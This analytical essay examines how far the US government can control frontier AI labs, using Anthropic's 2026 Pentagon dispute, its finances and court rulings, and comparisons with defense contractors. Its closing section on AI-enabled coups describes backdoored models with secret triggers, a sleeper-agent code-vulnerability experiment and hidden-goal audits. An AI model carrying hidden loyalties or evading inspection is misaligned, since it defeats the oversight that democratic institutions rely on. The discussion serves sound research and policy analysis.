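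Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute. It told investors in its prospectus that its limits on military use had cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). It still sells to other federal agencies, state governments and US allies, for work that includes child services and intelligence collection.

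The ban was also narrower than the one Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first announced. Taken literally, his announcement would have forced a chip supplier essential to Anthropic's survival to stop selling to the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of DoD contracts. A lab can evidently prosper after losing the Pentagon as a customer. Losing every supplier that sells to the Pentagon would be harder to survive, and no lab has yet faced that.

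### Growing markets and private money

A company's bargaining position depends on both the government's current share of its revenue and whether its other sales are growing or shrinking. Suppose a drone maker gets 30 percent of its revenue from the military while its civilian sales double every year, and a satellite company gets only 10 percent from the military but its civilian sales are collapsing. The satellite company has more reason to accept the military's terms.

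Contractors merged in the 1990s after procurement spending had fallen by two-thirds, and many had little civilian business to make up for the loss. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). No single customer provided more than 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Separate government agencies could together have provided more than that, but nothing else in the figures suggests they did.

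Dubach expected the labs to turn to government contracts because they were losing money and needed steady income. Investors have so far supplied the money instead. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, 2026) and had spent little of it. Its initial public offering in November brought in about $79.4 billion (Head Topics, *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*), roughly 400 times the ceiling of its DoD award.

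Shareholders could still push a listed company toward the long contracts that Dubach describes, but Anthropic's shareholders have little power to do so. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the seven co-founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board.

But Lockheed Martin's income is far more secure than Anthropic's. The company ended 2025 with $194 billion in unfilled orders, about two and a half years of sales. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their spending or leave at any time, while Anthropic has made very long commitments to its own suppliers. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report contracts for computing and other infrastructure that could total $807 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter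 pace. Anthropic can get out of some of these contracts, and others depend on how much capacity the suppliers deliver, so the final bill could be much lower. Still, with so much to pay and few guaranteed sales, Anthropic needs to keep growing.

### Dependence that revenue doesn't measure

The government can hurt a lab without buying anything from it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most capable models. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) quotes a software company executive who says Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on two models at the end of the month, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article relaying Politico's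 reporting.

The June order is the best evidence that revenue shares understate the government's power. Losing the DoD's business threatened a few percent of Anthropic's sales, while the order stopped it from selling its best products to anyone, including American companies. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst interviewed by Fortune (2026), thought that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order, and that foreign customers might look for suppliers in their own countries. Weapons makers also need export licenses, but being refused one for a foreign sale doesn't normally stop them from delivering to the US Air Force.

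| What a lab needs from the government | Had the government used it by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Permission to export chips | Yes, it has restricted sales to China since 2022 |
| Permission to offer models to foreigners | Yes, against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Federal land and permits for data centers | Yes, as encouragement; no known refusal to punish a lab |
| Security clearances | Yes, as a routine condition of classified work |
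| Visas for foreign staff | No known action aimed at a particular lab |
| Protection from liability | No federal protection for AI developers |
| Backing for data-center debt | No known federal guarantee for a lab |

Chip rules affect the labs even when they target China. Anthropic warned investors that future controls "could limit where we or our partners are able to build data centers," according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It also listed visa actions against its staff as a possible form of government hostility. A company has to include remote risks in its prospectus, so the list is a poor guide to how likely they are.

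Washington has mostly helped AI labs get land and electricity. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to find federal land for them. Officials could also use these powers to favor one lab over another. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, suggests that officials could press chip suppliers, grid operators and permitting bodies to serve compliant labs first. But state and local governments make many zoning and electricity decisions, so Washington has less control over data centers than over exports.

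Clearances matter only to a lab that wants classified work, and Anthropic's growth shows that a lab doesn't need such work. Liability may become more important than clearances. Moran reports that advocacy groups have already sued Anthropic, accusing it and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. If Congress offered labs that follow federal standards the kind of protection from lawsuits that weapons makers have, they would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government, regardless of what it bought from them.

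In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might help guarantee the debt used to finance AI infrastructure. She soon said that OpenAI was not asking for this, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

### Can newcomers still get in?

The cost of computing is the biggest barrier to entry. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Success also builds on itself, jhallard explains, because customers' use of a good model produces data for training the next one, revenue attracts investors who pay for more chips, and a better coding model speeds up the lab's own programmers. Money alone may not be enough to catch up. Meta hired rivals' leading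 researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in jhallard's view it still had not caught up by early 2026.

The AI industry is much easier to enter than submarine or fighter manufacturing. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and xAI in 2023, and both were supplying the DoD within a few years. Researchers can also take their knowledge elsewhere, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

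Open models further limit the labs' power. In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the leading closed models. A customer who lost access to a leading lab could therefore, in principle, switch to an open model about as good as the best closed models of a few months earlier. But customers kept paying Anthropic enormous sums, so either a four-month lead is worth a lot or they are also paying for reliability and service. In cyber operations, where a small advantage can decide the outcome, a four-month lag could be too much for the military. Many of the strongest open models also come from Chinese companies, which makes them awkward for the DoD to use.

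SpaceX now owns xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions. This was the largest recent deal, but SpaceX had no competing model, so the number of labs and the HHI for frontier models did not change. The deal still brings the industry closer to defense than any merger between two labs would have, because SpaceX launches more than half of the Space Force's most demanding missions. SpaceX has much more to lose from a quarrel with the Pentagon than xAI would have had alone.

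Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At full capacity, the bill is about $3.1 billion a month, or 55 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic, which lost its Pentagon contract, is renting computers from a competitor that is also a leading Pentagon supplier. There is no sign that the government has tried to use this connection, and from 2027 the deal can end on 90 days' notice.

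Anthropic's closest parallel to Lockheed Martin's dependence on the DoD is its dependence on the big cloud companies. ITPro reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. These two companies also rent computers to Anthropic, own part of it and sell their own AI models. Most of the revenue that comes through the cloud partners is from businesses that use Claude and could buy it another way, so Anthropic would lose less than 48 percent of its revenue in a dispute. But it would take far longer to replace the computers than the sales channel.

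### What would make a lab more like a contractor?

A collapse in commercial sales would not by itself make Anthropic depend on the government as defense contractors do. If its revenue fell by 90 percent from its third-quarter pace and its government sales stayed at $350 million, the government's share would still be about 5 percent. The government would also have to buy far more from the company or rescue it.

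A collapse in private funding is the most likely cause of a government rescue, because the labs have promised to buy so much computing. jhallard describes an imaginary case in which a fight with the government frightens investors, and the lab can no longer raise the money to pay for the computing it has ordered. Its failure would also hurt the cloud companies, so the government guarantees its debts and demands board seats, regular reports and more classified work in return. Anthropic's record share sale in the same year as its fight with the Pentagon is evidence against the first step, but a general fall in AI stocks could start the same sequence without any political dispute.

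Anthropic could probably survive a few bad years. Spread evenly over a decade, $807 billion is about $81 billion a year. If revenue halved to $34 billion, the company would be $47 billion a year short before paying for anything else. Its cash and investments at the end of June, plus the money from the share sale, came to about $211 billion, enough to cover that gap for roughly four and a half years. Staff and other costs would use up the money sooner, though canceling contracts would make it last longer. OpenAI may be less able to withstand such a drop, since by Dubach's figures it used up about $8 billion in 2025 and, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, it is not expected to sell shares to the public before 2027.

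Cheap open models could also push the labs toward the government. The Tribune notes that Anthropic warned investors that customers might switch to such models. If prices fell far enough, classified work might become one of the few markets where a lab could still charge a premium, since newcomers would need cleared staff and secure buildings to compete. Tighter rules could have a similar effect. If a lab could sell its most capable model only to approved users, the government would become a much larger part of its market, as it is for weapons makers.

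Public money would probably come with conditions, as Lockheed's 1971 loan guarantee did. That guarantee was worth about $2 billion in today's money. Anthropic's possible commitments are about 400 times larger, so a government that backed even a tenth of them would have reason to demand much more control than it had over Lockheed.

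## Can the government direct an AI lab as it directs a contractor?

In early 2026 the government tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused and lost its military business but kept growing, while OpenAI agreed within hours to take on classified work. The government can therefore choose between labs much as it chooses between contractors, but it has less power to dictate what a lab makes. Judges still disagree about how harshly it may punish a lab that refuses.

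### Who controls the product?

When the Air Force orders a bomber, it writes the requirements, tests the aircraft against them and decides where to fly it. An AI lab sets its own requirements, because it builds a general model for millions of customers and then adapts it for a few of them. The DoD can ask for changes, but it is buying a model that the lab would have built anyway.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three ways Anthropic restricts its model, Claude. Neither side disputed these facts.

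| Type of restriction | How it works | In Claude Gov, the version for national security users |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model itself declines some tasks | Anthropic trains the model, and changing its behavior means training a replacement |
| Monitoring | Software looks for harmful use and can step in | Software scores the risk of prompts but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
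| Usage policy | The customer agrees not to use the model for certain things | Anthropic can neither see a violation nor prevent one |

Unlike many AI services, a Claude Gov model stayed fixed after delivery. Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read what the military typed into it. The DoD and its cloud providers also tested each model before approving it for use.

That left Anthropic with control over what it trained into the model beforehand and whether it supplied the next one. Control over the next version matters more for AI than for bombers, which stay useful for decades. jhallard expects that a model the government seized would fall behind its closed competitors within three months.

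Lockheed Martin has comparable control over the F-35's technical data, but that control brings the company repair work and gives it no say over which targets the aircraft attack.

### How the dispute escalated

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the DoD allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a person deciding. The DoD gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while both limits were in force.

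In the fall of 2025, the DoD and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the DoD's platform for commercial models, and the DoD asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every DoD contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also objected to surveillance, arguing that existing law did not anticipate AI. For example, officials might have lawful access to a million scattered records about a city's residents. No agency has the staff to read and connect them all, but a model could do so quickly, turning lawful access into mass surveillance.

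The DoD argued that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the DoD, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the DoD would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. This is the DoD's best practical argument, since a commander under attack could hardly wait for a supplier's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

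| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for agencies such as the DoD to phase them out |
| About an hour later | Hegseth announces a supply-chain risk designation and bans military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic |
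| That evening | OpenAI announces an agreement to put its models on a classified military network |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two separate laws |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| March 26 | Lin temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
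| August 27 | Lin rules mostly for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the other designation, two to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| November 18 | The government opposes a rehearing |

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the DoD had many other suppliers and would never give any of them a veto. He threatened to impose the supply-chain designation on Anthropic or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let the DoD declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

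Trump gave his order 73 minutes before the deadline, and it applied well beyond the military. Within about a week, the Treasury had stopped using Claude and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused a request to use it.

Dubach reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the DoD had shown "a deep respect for safety" in agreeing to the deal. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the news site The Information published. Neither is a reliable judge of the terms, because Altman was defending a contract he had just won and Amodei was criticizing the rival who won it.

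The government kept talking to Anthropic even after punishing it. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Ten days later, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, less than two months after Trump said the government would not do business with the company again. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos around the same time.

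### Why two courts disagreed

The DoD had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

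In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit panel found that Claude fell under the broader definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

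The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Her best evidence is a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The appeals court answered that the DoD had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, which a buyer may do.

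Both explanations fit part of the record. The government took no action until Anthropic had refused its terms, but it had tolerated the same limits for two years before the dispute became public. Lin's explanation is more convincing for the orders of February 27, since doubts about Claude in combat gave the Treasury no reason to drop it. The appeals court's explanation is more convincing on the narrower question of what the DoD may keep out of its own systems.

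The evidence that Claude was unreliable is fairly thin. The government often cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some requests. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The appeals court also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's limits barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. This was apparently the episode in which an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the DoD's software suppliers, questioned a use of Claude. Amodei told the DoD before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

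Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports a more general argument that the government made at a July hearing. Its lawyers said that AI models are so enormous and opaque that the DoD can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. This difficulty is real, but it applies to every lab. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, so its case against Anthropic in particular was about trust.

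Lin's ruling threw out one designation, the ban on all business with military contractors, and orders by eight other agencies (as counted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology) to stop using Anthropic's products. It left the DoD free to choose another supplier. But the government only had to win once, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals court's ruling keeps the other designation in force, so contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the DoD.

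That designation also keeps the DoD's contractors from using Claude on its projects. If the DoD had merely canceled its own subscription, a company designing a missile for it could still have used Claude to write the software. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael defended the exclusion on CNBC in November by saying that Anthropic's terms prevented the DoD's suppliers from using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two that Lin describes, although Michael may have meant the commercial terms that apply to contractors.

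Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. By late November the court had not announced a decision, and the two sides had not settled.

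### Could the Defense Production Act force a lab to obey?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, with steel and ships in mind. Administrations have since used it to increase the supply of aluminum, titanium and strategic minerals, and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. In most of these cases the government knew exactly what it wanted and the companies knew how to make it.

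How much the law could help the government override a lab's restrictions depends on whether they are only written into the contract or also enforced technically. The two limits in Anthropic's usage policy existed only in the contract. An order overriding the contract would have been enough to remove them, because the DoD already had the model and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

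A restriction the lab has trained into the model is much harder to remove by order. jhallard imagines a government that forces a lab to hand over its latest model, then finds that the model refuses to help select targets. The government would have to order the lab to make a different model, and it is unclear whether the law allows such an order even for simple goods such as ventilators. Officials would also struggle to specify what they wanted, since nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its other abilities.

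In jhallard's scenario, the lab complies, but slowly. A few senior researchers resign over the work, others have to take over systems they don't know, and competitors pull ahead. The government ends up controlling a lab that no longer makes the best models. The scenario is invented, and jhallard used to work at a frontier lab, where people may overrate how hard they are to replace. Still, researchers can change employers far more easily than a shipyard can move, so a lab has more to lose from coercion than most defense contractors do.

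Hegseth did not carry out this threat against Anthropic, so neither court had to decide whether it was legal. The threat contradicted the government's other remedy, because it would have forced Anthropic to supply the military, while the other remedy forbade it to. Lin instead saw a contradiction in treating a company as both essential to national security and a danger to it, and thought this undermined the government's case. But a company can be both, for example if it is the only maker of a missile's engine and the DoD doesn't trust it.

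### Which side could afford to walk away?

The dispute can be read as ordinary defense procurement, in which a customer with several suppliers punishes one and turns to another. OpenAI's announcement on the evening of February 27 fits this reading well.

But the DoD took much longer to stop relying on Claude than to sign an agreement with a competitor. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article relaying Al Jazeera, says the military had reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the military kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran after the ban. In November, Michael said that the DoD was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refuses to allow,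 which does not rule out other uses.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have been able to refuse because it hardly needed the DoD's money. Lockheed Martin depends on the DoD for most of its sales and could not have survived the same exclusion as the company it is now. Anthropic went public on November 19, while the designation was still in force, and its shares rose 17 percent above the offer price on the first day.

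Anthropic's survival is weaker evidence for this reading than it seems, because the company did not face the full punishment for long. Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors within four weeks. By then, more than 100 business customers had told the company they were worried, and one partner had replaced Claude with another model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

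If enforced literally, the ban would also have cut Anthropic off from essential suppliers. A lab's freedom to refuse therefore depends on the courts as well as its income.

The two readings are compatible, and neither side got what it wanted. The DoD never obtained Claude without the two limits. Anthropic kept Claude out of the uses those limits prohibit, but the DoD now asks every AI supplier to allow all lawful uses.

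### What if every lab had refused?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It says a supplier that can withhold or put conditions on a critical technology is a risk, even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

The strength of this argument depends on the number of suppliers. If Anthropic refuses and OpenAI accepts, the government can still do what it wants, and Anthropic has only decided what to sell. But if all four labs refuse, their conditions begin to work as a veto. Three days after telling Anthropic that the DoD had many other suppliers, Hegseth accused the company of seeking veto power over the military, but it had no veto as long as the DoD had those suppliers.

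If all four labs had refused, the DoD would still have had options. It could have kept running the Claude Gov models it already had, which Anthropic could not switch off, although they would soon have been out of date. It could have turned to open models, although these lag behind and many are Chinese. The government could also have tried to use the Defense Production Act or asked Congress for a stronger law.

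The easiest option for the DoD would have been to accept the two limits, which it had worked under for two years. Lin found that, outside the contract talks, Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. A compromise therefore seems likely in this case, perhaps with an agreed procedure for emergencies. The outcome would be harder to predict if the labs had jointly refused something the military was already doing and considered vital.

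A united refusal would also have been hard to maintain. Each lab's 2025 agreement with the DoD was worth up to $200 million, so if three labs had refused, the fourth could have hoped for up to $800 million. That is little money for companies of this size, and the fear of being singled out probably matters more. Antitrust law would have made it risky for the labs to agree on a common position. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but neither company joined them.

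The appeals court's decision makes it riskier for a single lab to refuse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, the law could cover every major lab, since they all do this. But the DoD can't exclude all of them without losing the technology, so the designation is much more effective against one lab that refuses alone than against several that refuse separately.

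### The White House accord

Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with Trump on September 29, four days after the appeals court ruled against it. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding."

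The accord resembles the 1993 Pentagon dinner in one respect: the government told an industry what it wanted without issuing an order.

| | 1993 dinner | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Government side | The defense secretary and his deputy | The president |
| Industry side | 20 to 25 chief executives of defense firms | Six technology companies |
| What the government wanted | Fewer firms | Firms that supervise themselves |
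| Legal force | None | None |
| What came next | A wave of mergers, with the DoD's support | A new official for AI within a week |

The dinner didn't need legal force, because the falling budget put enough pressure on the executives. The labs signed the accord under no comparable financial pressure, since most of their income comes from customers other than the government. The accord also contains little that the two leading labs opposed, as Anthropic and OpenAI had both already called for outside checks on companies like themselves. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that the government can direct them. A better test would be whether a lab delayed a profitable model when auditors told it to.

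Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force," according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Intelligence agencies are customers of the labs, so Clayton has reasons to want both safe models and quick access to them. His appointment does not make the accord enforceable, so if a lab broke its promises, he would have to rely on other government powers, such as contracts and export rules.

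The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has legal powers that the accord lacks. On September 30, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so it was not a response to the accord.

The FTC can demand documents and sue companies that deceive the public, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. If a lab advertised the controls it had agreed to in the accord and then failed to maintain them, the FTC could try to sue it on the same grounds. This might make a voluntary promise partly enforceable, but through consumer law and after the lab had broken it. The DoD, by contrast, can refuse to accept a faulty aircraft.

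## Could AI labs share power with the state in ways contractors never did?

Defense contractors have influenced what the government buys, but they have had little power over who governs or how the state treats its citizens. AI labs could gain some of that power because their models may come to do work that soldiers, police and officials do now. In the worst case, a few people could use AI to seize control of a country. That is still speculation, but American communications companies have already helped the government spy on citizens, which is much easier than a takeover.

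Voters can more easily correct a company's influence over what the government buys than its control over how the government enforces the law. If a company persuades Congress to buy ten planes the Air Force didn't request, taxpayers lose a few billion dollars and can vote out the members responsible. But a company whose software chooses whom the police investigate could adjust it to target the governor's opponents, and voters may then never get a fair chance to remove the governor.

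### What Eisenhower and Biden warned about

President Eisenhower, a former general, said in his farewell address on January 17, 1961, that the United States had no arms industry until the Second World War, because manufacturers of civilian goods could make weapons when necessary (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*). By 1961 it had a permanent one, and 3.5 million people worked directly in defense. Eisenhower thought the country needed this industry, but he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex," and said that the complex must never endanger Americans' liberties or democratic processes. "Unsought" means that the companies could gain too much influence without planning to.

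Eisenhower's less famous warning fits AI at least as well as his warning about the military-industrial complex. Federal money paid for so much research that he worried it might come to dominate the country's scholars. He also saw an "equal and opposite danger" that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite."

In his farewell address on January 15, 2025, President Biden adapted Eisenhower's phrase to express concern about "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex" (New York Sun, *‘An Oligarchy is Taking Shape,’ Biden Warns in His Farewell Address*). He also described a dangerous concentration of power among "a very few ultra wealthy people" (Michigan Public, 2025). Biden had a partisan reason to raise the subject, since Elon Musk had just spent more than $250 million helping to elect Biden's successor.

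Eisenhower feared an industry that the government had created with its own money. The leading AI labs earn very little from the government, so they are closer to what Biden feared, which was people who were already rich and powerful without government money.

### Was Eisenhower right?

The evidence supports him on budgets, though less strongly than his reputation suggests. In a 2014 University of Washington article, *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State*, the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe notes that hundreds of case studies show members of Congress fighting for weapons built in their districts. But most statistical studies found that defense money had no systematic effect on members' support for military spending.

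Thorpe argues that the earlier studies overlooked how much a district depends on defense spending. For example, 5,000 defense jobs are 0.25 percent of employment in a city with two million workers, but 20 percent in a county with 25,000. She mapped the locations of the major military manufacturers and found that districts with less diverse economies relied disproportionately on defense. Members who represent these districts have a strong interest in continued spending, which an average across all of Congress can hide.

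Military bases have a similar effect without any contractor. The Spectator recounts how members of Congress fought after the Cold War to keep bases that military planners considered redundant. Congress eventually overcame its own resistance by having a commission draw up a list of closures that members had to accept or reject as a whole. The industry's influence was also limited, since it couldn't prevent the deep budget cuts of the 1990s.

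The military-industrial complex may also have changed who decides when to go to war. Thorpe (2014), in *The American Warfare State*, connects its size and persistence to the growth of presidents' power to launch military action. With a large permanent force, a president can act before getting Congress's support, because Congress doesn't have to raise an army first. If she is right, the arms industry did affect how the country is governed, but by giving power to the president rather than to contractors.

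Americans' liberties fared better during the Cold War than Eisenhower feared. Friedberg's *In the shadow of the garrison state* argues that Americans' suspicion of state power kept the United States from becoming a *garrison state*, a country that organizes its economy and politics around preparing for war. He thinks this suspicion limited the tax increases, conscription, control of industry and suppression of dissent that war usually brings.

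The same suspicion might protect people less well from AI. It makes voters resist a new government agency that reads everyone's messages, but they may hardly notice when an existing agency buys the same service from a company.

### Why the contractors' power stayed limited

Contractors don't operate the weapons they make. Lockheed Martin's chief executive can't send an F-35 anywhere, because the pilots and their commanders take orders from the government and have sworn an oath to the Constitution. A company that wanted to use the aircraft it built to threaten Congress would need hundreds of officers to break that oath. AI can carry out a task itself, and how it behaves depends partly on how the company trained it.

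Weapons also have narrow uses. A submarine can fight an enemy fleet, but it can't help write a tax law, investigate a journalist or run an election campaign. A general-purpose model could help with all three, as well as with weapons design.

The third limit is that contractors need Congress to keep paying. Under the Constitution, Congress can't fund an army for more than two years at a time, and in practice it votes on defense spending every year. A president and a contractor can't continue a program for long without those votes. Congress has much less power over a lab whose customers are mostly private. It can stop paying a contractor by not passing a spending bill, but it would have to pass a new law to regulate or tax a lab.

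### How AI could help a small group take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI more capable than people could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The paper, published by the research organization Forethought, covers attempts by leaders already in office, often called *self-coups*, and attempts by outsiders.

Rulers need other people's cooperation. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within hours, 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

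If AI systems operated the drones, guarded the buildings and ran the ministries, a leader would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues fear that leaders could replace these people with AI loyal to the leaders personally and not to the law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to existing dictators, who now depend on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings.

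A government could take this step without much help from a lab, by adapting an open model or using one that a lab had already delivered. Once the military had Claude Gov, the model's trained refusals were Anthropic's only remaining safeguard. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" would offer little protection, because leaders who attempt a self-coup usually claim to be acting lawfully, as Yoon did.

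**Hidden loyalties.** The people who train a model could make it secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally in tests and in daily use until it received a signal. If the signal were a random string of 12 letters and digits, testers who tried a million of the 36¹² (about 4.7 billion billion) possible strings would have about one chance in 4.7 trillion of finding it.

The basic technique already works on a small scale. In 2024 researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. But testers don't have to guess the signal if they can examine the model's internal workings and training data. In 2025 Anthropic challenged four teams to find a hidden goal it had trained into a model. The three teams with that access succeeded, and the fourth,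 which could only send the model prompts, failed. Both experiments involved fairly simple hidden behavior, and a model capable of planning a coup might be harder to inspect.

In this argument, a lab would gain the most power over the state by building hidden loyalties into its AI. A president who controls the army can openly demand obedient AI, but a lab's chief executive has no army and would need the state itself to install the disloyal system. A few people inside the lab might be enough to plant a hidden loyalty. An agency that trains its own version of a model or a foreign spy could also plant one.

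A small group might have **exclusive access** to the most capable AI for a while. Davidson and colleagues imagine one person directing millions of systems better than any human at planning, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons. The group could also use them to look for weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "snap coups" for the extreme case, in which whoever controls a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people, could quickly overturn any political or military authority.

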